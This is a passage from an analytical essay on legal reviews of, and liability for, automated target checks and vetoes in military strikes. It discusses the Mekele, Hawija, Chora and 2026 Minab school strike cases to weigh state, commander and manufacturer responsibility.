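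The Pentagon's own rules have already required something like a hold. Under a 2012 directive that Schmitt quotes, autonomous weapons outside certain permitted categories needed approval from senior officials before development. They had to be designed to finish an attack within the time the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator before continuing. The directive listed the legal review as a separate requirement. A government can therefore demand vetoes in the weapons it buys without first deciding whether international law requires them.

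Governments may have to make that demand early. Sari and Evans point out that Article 36 does not forbid a state to develop or possess a weapon it could never lawfully use, and that it does not apply to companies working independently of government. Many military AI firms now build products with private money before offering them for sale. If lawyers first review a missile at that stage and find that it needs a better sensor to recognize hospitals, the manufacturer may face an expensive redesign. Sari and Evans want the British defence ministry to tell companies in advance what the law requires. Schmitt also favours early reviews, because they can shape a design before anyone has spent money on parts that would fail the review.

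### After an update

Software changes more often than most weapons, and an update can make a check better or worse. Buchan thinks a weapon needs another review only after a "material change". He would require one if engineers altered a program that defends a state's own networks so that it pursued attackers into the attackers' networks, but not if they made a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel. He rejects the view that AI weapons need continuous review. Australia's guide, by contrast, extends the review of autonomous weapons into their time in service, and Britain has said that any change in a system's use or capability will lead to a further review.

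Afina also wants repeated reviews, particularly of systems that keep learning in use. Some systems change quickly and others hardly at all, so instead of a fixed interval she suggests auditing software that would monitor a program and flag when its performance had changed enough to need a full review. In 2023 the United States issued a political declaration on military AI, which 57 states had endorsed by November 2024. It contains a similar commitment that states should ensure self-learning or continuously updated systems have not lost "critical safety features". A veto is a good example of such a feature.

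Whether a change to a machine check is material should depend more on test results than on what the engineers meant to change. Compressing a model to fit a smaller computer ruined one model's score in the WARBENCH tests, though the change may seem as minor as making a drone lighter. Adding a clinic to a no-strike list is routine upkeep. Raising the score at which the check stops a strike changes no code, but it may let through many more mistakes, so it needs a new test unless the reviewers have already tested that setting.

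A check's overall score can also improve while the check gets worse at some kinds of case. Suppose the old version caught 160 of 200 mistaken strikes in a test, and the retrained version catches 166. The new version may catch 20 that the old one missed and miss 14 that the old one caught. If most of those 14 are strikes on clinics without an emblem, a force working where clinics seldom display one would be worse off with the update. Reviewers therefore need to see which cases changed as well as the totals.

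The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* argues that frontline innovation as fast as Ukraine's strains American policy on weapons reviews. If an enemy finds a pattern that hides ambulances from a check, engineers might retrain the software within days. Waiting months for a full review would leave troops with a check they know the enemy can beat. Reviewers could instead approve a range of updates in advance and specify the tests each must pass. An update would need a full review if it failed those tests or gave the check more power, for example by turning a warning into a veto.

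To make such an arrangement work, reviewers would need records of:

- the exact version and settings that the testers used;
- the source and age of the training images, and the kind of sensor that took them;
- missed cases and false alarms, listed separately for different sites, terrain and weather;
- attempts to fool the check;
- for a check inside a weapon, where the weapon went after it broke off an attack;
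- holds, vetoes and overrides in real operations, with what investigators later found at each target.

Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, which leaves reviewers without adequate information. It also opposes fielding systems early and withdrawing those that fail, because the failures would harm civilians.

Even good records may not satisfy a lawyer. Buchan warns that if nobody can explain why a system distinguishes civilians from combatants so well, its success may be "more luck than judgement". He puts the burden on technical experts to show that the system is explainable, predictable and secure, and says reviewers should impose strict limits if the experts cannot. A program that succeeds in hundreds of independent trials is not just lucky, but its success may depend on something the testers failed to notice, such as every hospital in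 the test having a flat white roof. That danger is a strong reason to limit where a force may rely on the program.

### A shared standard

Galliott and Scholz propose a review standard for recognizing protected objects, with open code and images. They find a precedent in the Saint Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states renounced small explosive projectiles. Those states reserved the right to reach a further understanding whenever someone drew up "a precise proposition" in response to scientific improvements in weapons. Galliott and Scholz consider their minimally-just AI, with its short list of things a weapon must not hit, to be such a proposition. They also expect arms companies that decline to use the free software to face moral pressure.

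However, the declaration only invites states to agree on something. Article 36 does not make any international body responsible for writing or updating a standard. Each state is left to review its own weapons. Those that do usually keep their reviews secret, and most states are not known to conduct any. A recommended standard also would not entitle a reviewer to reject a lawful missile that fell short of it. States have taken some steps towards openness, though mainly by sharing procedures, which is much easier than sharing the software inside a missile. France has proposed that states exchange information about their procedures, and in 2022 six states, including the United States, put forward a set of good practices.

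Open data helps enemies look for weaknesses, and it also has technical problems. Many weapons and drones use infrared cameras, in which painted emblems are hard to see, so a large collection of ordinary photographs of red crosses would help only a little. Manufacturers could also train their software on the same public images that reviewers use to test it, which would raise scores even if the software was no better at recognizing a hospital it had never seen.

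A more modest scheme would share the test but keep the software secret. A neutral organisation could keep a hidden collection of images of hospitals, schools and lawful targets, taken with several kinds of sensor, and run each check on it inside the owner's secure facilities. It would then publish the rates of missed cases and false alarms. Governments might refuse to publish even these rates, because an enemy would learn from them how often a disguise was likely to succeed. But if they agreed, reviewers in smaller states would have figures they could not produce themselves, and a commander who left a well-tested check switched off could no longer claim that nobody knew whether it worked.

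## Who answers when a veto fails or is overridden

Suppose an air force runs a well-tested check on the warehouse, the check raises no alarm, and the strike kills the patients in the clinic. Nobody can put software on trial or make it pay compensation, so any liability must fall on the state, the people who planned and ordered the strike, their superiors, or the people who built and approved the check. The law applies a different test to each. A state may therefore owe compensation for a strike in which nobody committed a crime, and sometimes nobody is liable at all.

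### Who can be liable, and for what

Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for breaches "if the case demands". Claimants must prove a breach, but not that anyone intended harm. Because Article 57 requires effort rather than results, they must show that the force neglected a precaution it could feasibly have taken. Finding a court is often harder, because international tribunals need the consent of both states and national courts generally refuse to hear claims about a foreign government's military operations.

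Individuals face prosecution only if they had a guilty mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, covers "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians, and launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive harm. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal set a lower threshold in 2003, when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo. It held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes attacking them recklessly, but not negligently. Recklessness here roughly means knowing of a serious risk that the targets are civilians and attacking anyway. Neither the Statute nor the Protocol makes failing to verify a target a crime in itself.

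Superiors can be guilty if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their control. The Rome Statute applies this rule to military commanders who knew or should have known of the crimes. But a prosecutor must also prove the subordinate's crime. If the officer who approved the strike made an honest mistake, there is no crime for the superior to prevent or punish. Article 86 of the Protocol is broader, because it refers to breaches and allows disciplinary as well as criminal responsibility.

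The people who build and review the check are further from the strike. An engineer could be an accomplice for knowingly helping a force attack civilians, but not for writing a poor program. Victims might sue the manufacturer under national law, but American courts protect military contractors that followed reasonably precise government specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew about. A company that hid tests in which its check missed clinics at night would lose that protection. Weapons reviewers are usually state officials, so the state answers for their carelessness, and they are more likely to lose their jobs than to go to prison.

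Armed forces can also discipline people for breaking procedure. An officer who releases a held strike without opening the image may lose their command even if the target was lawful. Discipline is the easiest kind of responsibility to impose because it doesn't require criminal intent or a civilian death.

### The bombing of Mekele

The most useful precedent on state liability involves a computerised aiming system. On 5 June 1998, early in a border war with Ethiopia, Eritrea sent four aircraft, one at a time, to the Ethiopian town of Mekele, whose airport housed military planes. The Eritrea Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Partial Award, Central Front, Ethiopia's Claim 2* (2004) describes the attacks. The aircraft reportedly had computers designed to release the bombs at the right moment after the pilot lined up the target and pressed a switch. The first aircraft strafed the airport, and the second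 dropped cluster bombs on or near the runway. The third dropped its cluster bombs on the Ayder School and the surrounding neighbourhood, about seven kilometres from the airport. An hour later, the fourth hit the same neighbourhood.

Eritrea admitted the earlier strike on the school, called it an accident, and denied the later one. Ethiopia argued that two aircraft with computers set for different targets could hardly have hit the same wrong place by chance, so Eritrea must have intended it. The Commission agreed that such a coincidence was unlikely but was not convinced that the strikes were deliberate. It reasoned that Eritrea had every reason to use its few aircraft against Ethiopia's stronger air force, and nothing to gain from the two sides bombing each other's towns. It also thought that Eritrea's "utterly inexperienced" pilots and programmers might have loaded the same wrong data into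 both computers. The third pilot, on a first mission, might have released the bombs too early, and the fourth might have aimed at the smoke.

The Commission could not determine which explanation was right, but it still held Eritrea liable. It applied Article 57 as customary law and did not object to the target, the weapons or even the novice pilots, since Eritrea had hardly anyone else. But two of the three bombing runs had been far from their intended targets, which the Commission took as clear evidence of "a lack of essential care". Eritrea had also barely investigated. The air force's deputy commander questioned only the third pilot, who reported hitting the target, and did not have either aircraft or its computer inspected. Eritrea then refused to identify the pilots, and the Commission drew adverse inferences because Eritrea had withheld evidence.

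The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Final Award, Ethiopia's Damages Claims* (2009) awarded $2.5 million, about half of what Ethiopia had claimed, for 60 deaths, 168 injuries, medical costs and damaged buildings. The money was payable to the Ethiopian state, not directly to the victims.

Eritrea could not escape liability by blaming its computers, and Ethiopia did not have to show what had gone wrong inside them. Claimants against a force whose machine check failed could make a similar argument, but their evidence would usually be weaker. Two failures in three attempts suggest carelessness far more strongly than one mistaken strike in a thousand, especially if the force investigates the mistake and opens its records. The Commission also required "clear and convincing evidence". Because neither country disputed that the key rules on attacks were customary law, the Commission never had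 to address an objection like the American one to the duty of constant care.

### When the check raises no alarm

If the check misses the clinic in the warehouse, the state's liability depends on what else the planners did. If they also sent a drone, asked the aid organisation for its current addresses, and used a check with a good record at similar sites, they probably did everything feasible. The check in the earlier worked example misses one mistaken strike in five, so a force that uses it carefully will still kill some civilians by mistake, and nobody will be liable for those deaths. The families may receive a voluntary payment but have no right to one.

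The state is much more likely to be held responsible if the planners relied on the check alone, or used it at night when reviewers had approved it only for daylight. Even then, an officer is unlikely to be convicted of a crime. In the worked example, only about one in 234 of the strikes that the check lets through is mistaken. An officer who trusts the check's result neither intends to hit a clinic nor knowingly takes a serious risk of hitting one.

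Critics fear that the absence of an alarm will be used as an excuse. In criminal law they are partly right, because a reassuring result is good evidence of an honest belief. It should be a much weaker excuse for the state, because a check can reassure planners only about the dangers it examines. When a Dutch air strike in Iraq caused a disaster, the cause was a danger that the official calculation had left out.

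On the night of 2–3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s in the American-led coalition bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in the town of Hawija. Explosives inside the factory blew up, destroying hundreds of buildings. The Dutch government counts at least 70 civilian deaths. *Court orders the Netherlands to provide more evidence in Hawija case*, an account of the litigation by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives a figure of at least 85. American staff had prepared the usual collateral damage estimate before the attack. The Dutch state said in court that the estimate indicated only a very small risk of harm, limited to damage to one neighbouring building.

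The estimate covered the effects of the bombs but not of the explosives in the factory. The Intercept (2022) quotes emails in which the chief of targets at US Central Command insisted that the estimate was "perfectly accurate" and that the method "does not account for secondary explosions." Both claims could be true. NL Times (2022) reports that the American who made the calculation said afterwards that there was no information about how much ammunition the factory held or what type. The American said the ammunition's effects were therefore impossible to calculate, and it was "not reasonable to assume that there would be no collateral damage."

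The chief of targets also wrote that the staff had spent hours "working and reworking this target" to make the estimate "executable". Planners could likewise adjust a strike until it passes a machine check. Switching to a smaller bomb or a safer angle of attack protects civilians, but no adjustment could make the estimate include explosives that the method was designed to exclude.

The Netherlands also had a human veto. A Dutch officer at the coalition's air headquarters in Qatar, known as the red card holder, could block strikes that fell outside Dutch rules of engagement. Airwars, citing the defence ministry's own investigation, reports that this officer knew the damage might exceed the estimate. According to DutchNews.nl's *Defence ministry was aware Hawija bombing was risky* (2020), military chiefs had received the same warning and went ahead because they considered the expected effect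 "not excessive given the expected military advantage". The Dutch therefore knew that the estimate left out a danger, and accepted that danger without a reliable figure for its size.

An official inquiry led by former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager, the Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija (2025), found that the Netherlands had known of the risks. It also found that the then defence minister, Jeanine Hennis, had repeatedly misinformed parliament, as DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reports. Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* describes the systematic errors that the inquiry found had contributed to the deaths, and the reforms the cabinet promised in response. The government has apologised and pays for projects in the town, but it maintains that the strike was lawful. In June 2026, the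 defence minister again refused to compensate individual victims, saying that payments could set a precedent and would be hard to distribute fairly, according to Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026).

Survivors have sued the Dutch state in The Hague. Their lawyer, Liesbeth Zegveld, argues that the state knew or should have known that the strike could kill a huge number of civilians, and that it never seriously calculated the impact of a factory explosion. The state relied on the damage estimate and on observation of the area before the strike, but said it could not produce the supporting documents because most were American secrets. On 17 January 2024, the district court ordered the state to further explain and document its claim that the Dutch military could not have known the bombing would hit civilians. The Nuhanovic Foundation, which helps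 war victims seek redress, lists the case as ongoing.

The court does not appear to have decided whether the Dutch were entitled to rely on the estimate. But its interim judgment suggests that a state cannot cite a favourable result while keeping everything behind it secret. A force relying on a machine check in court would have to show what data the check used and what it did not examine. If the software looked only for emblems, the absence of an alarm is no evidence against the building being an unmarked clinic.

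### When an officer overrides a correct finding

Suppose the check identifies the clinic, but an officer overrides it and orders the strike. In a claim for compensation, the finding shows that the force had information pointing to a clinic, so the state will probably be liable unless it can show that the officer had a good reason to disbelieve the finding. Whether the officer had a duty to obey the check is a separate question.

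The officer's criminal liability depends on what he or she looked at and believed:

- If the officer opened that morning's photograph, saw the patients queuing and understood what they were, the strike was a knowing attack on a clinic.
- If the officer knew that about one alert in four was right and released the strike without looking, a court that applies the Galić standard could find recklessness. The Rome Statute's general rule is stricter. It requires a person to mean to cause a result or to be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events, and a one-in-four chance falls well short of that.
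- If the officer looked carefully, saw what seemed to be weapons crates in the yard and wrongly concluded that the red crescent was fake, there was no crime. There may not even have been a breach.

Override records can also implicate superiors. A commander whose weekly reports show one officer releasing every paused strike within ten seconds has been put on notice. If that officer later recklessly attacks a clinic, the commander may have to explain why nobody retrained or replaced the officer. The force can discipline both of them before any crime occurs.

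### What a log can prove

A log of warnings and overrides makes it much easier to prove what an officer knew. Commanders may therefore fear that any override that goes wrong will look reckless afterwards, and follow the machine's warnings even when they have good reason to think them mistaken. In the worked example, an officer who cancels every paused strike avoids all legal risk but gives up 49 lawful strikes along with the 16 mistaken ones. If officers are afraid to release a hold, it works like an absolute veto, even though the system was designed to allow overrides.

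A logged alert does not by itself prove that the officer who overrode it acted wrongly. Most paused strikes are lawful, so most overrides after a proper second look will be correct. An override is incriminating when the officer did not take that second look. A log that records which images the officer opened, whom the officer called and why the strike went ahead will protect a careful officer.

An earlier Dutch case shows that a thin record can be just as damaging to a state. In June 2007, during fighting in Afghanistan's Chora district, Dutch forces bombed a *quala*, a walled residential compound. The government said that the Taliban had been using it to attack NATO troops. The Hague District Court (2022) held that the bombing was unlawful. It examined the state's reports, including logs from the hours before the bombing, and found that they did not support the government's claim. According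 to the claimants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, the court found that the state had not shown concretely enough that a reasonable commander had sufficient information to treat the compound as a military target.

The Lieber Institute's *Dutch Judgment on IHL Compliance in Chora District, Afghanistan* (2022) calls the Chora case unusual because the court decided it under Dutch tort law, although the outcome depended on the laws of war. Just Security's *Dutch Court, Applying IHL, Delivers Civil Judgment for Victims* reports that the Netherlands chose not to appeal and agreed to pay damages. If a state says that overriding a veto was justified, a court may similarly want to see a record of the reason made at the time.

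A log's value as evidence also depends on what people are supposed to write in it. Within hours of the Hawija strike, the commander of the Dutch detachment telephoned the ministry to say that civilians might have died, but did not mention suspected civilian deaths in the after-action report. The Sorgdrager inquiry thought the report should have mentioned them. A later panel of three outsiders cleared the commander, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026), a letter to parliament. The panel examined more than 500 such reports and found only one that mentioned suspected civilian casualties, because the practice was to record only what someone had observed.

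Anyone relying on those forms alone would have concluded that Dutch strikes almost never raised even a suspicion of civilian deaths. An override log of only confirmed facts would have the same defect, because it would omit the officer's doubts, which matter most in deciding whether the officer was reckless.

Someone also has to be able to find the records. The ministry told the Sorgdrager inquiry that a Dutch F-16's video from the morning after the strike had been overwritten. Staff found it in archives at Leeuwarden and Volkel in March 2025, two months after the inquiry had reported. Another committee blamed misunderstandings, staff changes and poor organisation, and found no sign that anyone had deliberately withheld the video.

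Better logs will not completely remove the pressure on officers to obey a veto, because an officer can be tried for a wrongful attack but almost never for a needless cancellation. Armed forces can reduce this imbalance by disciplining officers for failing to check the evidence rather than for making the wrong decision, and by investigating false alarms that stopped attacks on lawful targets as well as civilian deaths.

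### When a false alarm costs lives

Suppose an absolute veto wrongly blocks a strike on a missile launcher, which then fires on a city and kills thirty people. The people who fired the missile are responsible for that attack. The force whose strike was blocked has broken no rule on targeting, since it had no duty to attack. Its commanders are not guilty of failing to prevent a war crime either, since under that rule commanders are responsible only for forces under their control.

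A force's own soldiers, or their relatives, may have a claim under national law. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), Britain's Supreme Court allowed claims over soldiers killed in Iraq to go to trial. Some of these arose after a British tank crew fired on another British tank, and alleged that the ministry should have supplied technology to prevent this. If a faulty veto denied a platoon air support and soldiers died, their relatives could similarly argue that the ministry had supplied defective equipment. But the court warned against placing unrealistic burdens on the armed forces, and a commander's decisions in battle would be much harder to challenge than equipment choices made long before.

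The ministry might in turn have a contractual claim against the manufacturer if the check raised more false alarms than the contract allowed. If the check performed as promised, and reviewers had accepted its false-alarm rate for good reasons, probably nobody is liable. If the officer on duty could have overridden the veto, the force could at least ask why the officer did not. An officer who had clear evidence that the target was a launcher but was simply afraid to decide might face discipline.

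### When the check is off or was never fielded

A state whose force had a suitable check but left it off is liable if running the check was feasible and the planners did not adequately verify the target in some other way. Claimants seeking compensation may also have to show that the omission caused the deaths. In the worked example, the check and its reviewers together stop 12 of 20 mistaken strikes, so running the check would have had a 60% chance of preventing any given mistaken strike. That is enough for a court that asks whether prevention was more likely than not. If they had stopped only nine, the chance would be 45%, and the claim could fail.

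The Mekele ruling suggests that tribunals may not always be so strict. The Commission awarded compensation without identifying which precaution would have prevented the bombs from hitting the school.

An officer who switches off the check because its false alarms are annoying has probably been negligent, which is a disciplinary matter. Switching it off to avoid being warned about clinics is more serious. Many legal systems treat deliberately avoiding the truth much like knowing it, although prosecutors would still need evidence of that motive. If one command had the software and another did not, the state might be liable for not sharing it, but the official who forgot to send it would be very unlikely to have committed a war crime. If the state never acquired the check, existing law usually holds nobody responsible for its absence.

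A cautious military could therefore avoid incriminating logs by doing without the check. In the example, the force makes 20 mistaken strikes without the check and has no logged warnings. With the check, it makes eight, including four that the check missed and four that officers released despite an alert. The state would much rather answer for eight mistaken strikes than for 20. But the officers who approve strikes would benefit from omitting the check, because it creates four cases in which a prosecutor could prove that somebody had been warned.

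A blank record affects a state and an accused officer differently. An international tribunal may draw adverse inferences when a state withholds evidence, as the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission did against Eritrea, whereas a criminal court must give an accused officer the benefit of the doubt. The officers a log is most likely to incriminate should therefore not decide whether the check stays on.

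## The Minab school strike as a test of the argument

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, but reporting so far suggests the cause was a target file about ten years out of date, which still listed the school as part of the base. If the argument for a duty to use machine checks works for any real strike, it should work for this one, because the building could not move and the attackers chose when to start the war.

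### What happened at the school

The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, though many reports call it a girls' school. Airwars (2026), whose researchers checked names against independent sources, counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. In April, Minab's prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, a count that includes a six-month-old fetus. Some news reports in July still gave Iranian state media's figure of 168 children and 14 adults.

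The weapon was almost certainly an American Tomahawk cruise missile. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* notes that no other country in the war is known to operate Tomahawks, and that a video shows one hitting the neighbouring base that day. The fragments that Iran's state broadcaster displayed outside the ruined school look like Tomahawk parts, but KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that nobody could confirm where they came from.

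Accounts differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school, and on how much time passed between the impacts. The timing matters because Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first impact. A teacher who survived said the second missile came less than a minute later, which would have left no time to reassess. A Red Crescent doctor said the principal had moved children to a prayer room and telephoned parents before the second explosion, which suggests a longer gap.

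The United States has not formally admitted responsibility. According to Airwars, as of June it had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the IRGC base. A general from outside Central Command, which ran the campaign, submitted an investigation report in April. In July, President Trump said it was "possible" that old intelligence or an American mistake was to blame, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July nobody had ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. According to The Intercept, the Pentagon's civilian protection center may not investigate the strike.

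### The target file and the warnings

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside the base. By 2016 it had its own fence and entrance, and an analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found an outdoor play area in Google Earth imagery from 2017. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of children playing in the yard. The Defense Intelligence Agency's file still labelled the building as military, and officers at Central Command reportedly took the strike's coordinates from that file.

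One analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a tool with no link to the official target database. The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times report, describes the missed note and the unconnected computer systems as the two central failures that investigators found.

Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026) summarizes a CNN report, based on three anonymous sources, that the military's databases also contained automated warnings to revalidate old intelligence before using it. Senior commanders reportedly bypassed these warnings to save time. Analysts had thousands of records to update and started with mobile targets and those that threatened American forces. Fixed sites had a lower priority, so nobody updated the file on the base. The Pentagon has not confirmed this account.

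Reports conflict on the role of AI. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* dismissed early speculation about AI as wrong. In September, Bloomberg described the unreleased investigation, and Erfan (2026) summarized its findings for a partisan newsletter in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The headline overstates AI's role, because the summary lists overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. Staff had used Palantir's Maven system to build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent files, but it did not flag this one. Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was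 at fault.

These accounts may be compatible. The mistaken label was older than Maven, so AI did not create the error, but staff may have trusted Maven to catch it. The warnings may also have been in the databases but not carried over into Maven, though no published finding establishes that.

### Applying a simple check

Software could run three simple checks before a fixed target joins a strike list. It would check whether the newest evidence in the target's file is older than a set limit, say one year, compare the image in the file with a recent one, and look up the coordinates in public maps and directories. If any check revealed a problem, the software would hold the target until a person had looked at it.

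| Comparison | Available in February 2026? | Probable result at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the file | Yes, as a warning (reported) | Out of date (reported) |
| Recent imagery | Images existed (reported); Central Command's use of software to compare them is unconfirmed | A fence, a separate entrance and a playground (inferred from the images) |
| Public maps | Data existed (reported); an automatic link to the target file is unconfirmed | A school at the coordinates (inferred) |

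If CNN's sources are right, part of this check was already running and had produced a correct warning. Harici adds that a target needed a senior officer's approval to go on a strike list. If only targets with outdated files needed this approval, the system worked almost like a hold, and commanders released the target without the second look. If every target needed it, the system only issued a warning.

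Checking the file's age can also fail. US Senator Kaine (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the military "continued" to revalidate the school as a target after the analyst raised concerns in 2019. If someone renewed the file without looking at a new image, a check based on the date of the last approval could have treated it as current. The check should therefore use the date of the newest evidence.

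Software could probably have made the other two comparisons. Palantir already sold software that searched around a target for schools, although it is not publicly known whether anyone ran it on the Minab target. Erfan reports that after the strike, Palantir enabled Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag errors that human reviewers had missed. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, but it doesn't show that Central Command had one in February. By November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described the company's focus on civilian protection.

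A search of public maps would probably have found the school, because Just Security says that open mapping data reflected the building's new use and that the school had been online for years. The military's no-strike list might not have included it, since military records still showed the building as part of a base.

The fence had been up for about ten years, so there had been plenty of time to check. Even on the last day, someone could probably have compared two satellite images in minutes. But the first day's list had more than 1,000 targets, and a warning about old data must have appeared on many of the files.

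As an invented example, suppose that 400 of 1,000 files are out of date and that four of those 400 sites are now civilian. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 400 takes about 67 hours, and only one review in 100 finds a mistake. A hurried commander would be tempted to approve the whole batch. If comparisons with images and maps narrow the 400 to 20, including three of the four civilian sites, the reviews take three hours and 20 minutes, and about one in seven finds a mistake. A hold based on all three comparisons is much easier to justify than one based on age alone.

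Holding fire on this one building need not have delayed the rest of the attack. The base next door was still a lawful target. If a reviewer had found the school, planners could have removed it from the target list and considered striking the base at night, when the classrooms were empty.

### Competing legal readings

On the simplest reading, the planners broke existing law by failing to verify their target. A Just Security article argues that failing to keep intelligence current was a breach separate from hitting a civilian building. The target was fixed, American forces could observe it, and even unclassified images showed that the site had changed. The article finds these facts hard to reconcile with doing "everything feasible".

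None of the three states at war has joined Additional Protocol I, but customary law also imposes the duty to verify, so this reading still applies to the United States. An argument based on the duty of constant care would be weaker.

According to Just Security, the United States also considers an attack lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military. That standard would help a planner whose file looked current much more than a commander who knew the file had expired and approved the strike anyway. The warnings also matter for the presumption in the Pentagon's manual that buildings are protected. The old file indicated a military building, but a warning to update it before use was a good reason not to rely on it.

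This reading does not require a machine veto, since a planner could have verified the target without software by comparing the old image with a new one. But if the warnings were on the screen, commanders could hardly argue that the check was not feasible, and their breach would be failing to act on its result.

Another reading focuses on the software. Just Security warns that if Maven took in old target labels without verifying them, it may have given the error "a false aura of analytical confidence." On this view, planners must check their AI as well as their targets, which fits Wolf's argument that the duty to verify covers the tools planners rely on. If some staff did expect Maven to find outdated files, someone should have checked before the war whether it could.

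A veto that used only the military's own label for the site would have allowed the strike, and might have made the planners more confident. To be useful at Minab, it would have needed to check an independent source, such as public maps, and its users would have needed to know which sources it had searched.

On a third reading, the speed and scale of the campaign were to blame. Semafor points out that automation allows more strikes, so it could also produce deadly errors on a large scale. Human Rights Watch's argument about self-made time pressure applies here, because the United States chose the start date and the length of the first day's target list. The need to destroy missile launchers quickly does not excuse the haste, because analysts had ranked fixed sites like this one below the targets that needed rechecking first. That ranking makes it difficult to argue that the building was too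 urgent to recheck.

This reading gives the most support to a veto, though a limited one. Software could block any strike on a fixed site until someone attached a recent image and signed a statement that they had examined it. The software would only make sure that a person looked, as the duty to verify already requires, and would not have to decide whether the building was a school. Since commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings to save time, they should be able to override this veto only one target at a time, and should have to record their reasons.

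Even so, the law probably does not require this device, because a force could employ enough analysts to recheck every file. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had instead shrunk from ten people to one, and according to Erfan, no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

The case for punishing individuals depends on what they knew. The Just Security article argues that a war-crime conviction is unlikely, because nobody in the targeting chain appears to have known that the building was a school. It describes dereliction of duty under American military law, which covers negligence, as a more realistic charge. The article does not discuss the bypassed warnings, which would strengthen that charge but do less to prove a war crime. A commander who ignores a warning about old data knows that the file may be wrong, but not that children are in the building.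 If hundreds of files had the same warning, the risk at any one site might have seemed small, which would make even recklessness hard to prove. Erfan reports, however, that the UN considers the strike a likely war crime.

### What one strike cannot prove

A simple check would probably have caught the mistake at Minab, but that does not show that it would reduce civilian harm overall. The strike is a well-known example because it went wrong, and the check described here was designed after the causes were known, so it would be surprising if it failed. Even if it had caught the mistake in a real trial, one success in one attempt would rule out only a miss rate above 95%, at the confidence level used earlier.

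The published accounts do not show how many of the first day's other files were outdated, how many of those sites had changed, or how many lawful strikes the check would have paused. They also cannot show whether a better check would have led officers to take less care themselves, as some at Central Command may have done with Maven.

The Pentagon could answer some of these questions by running the check on the first day's full target list, using only the images and maps available on 27 February. If the check put the school and 20 other buildings on hold, officers could have reviewed them all in an afternoon. If it also put 300 real military buildings on hold, commanders in a hurry might have bypassed the hold on the school along with the rest.
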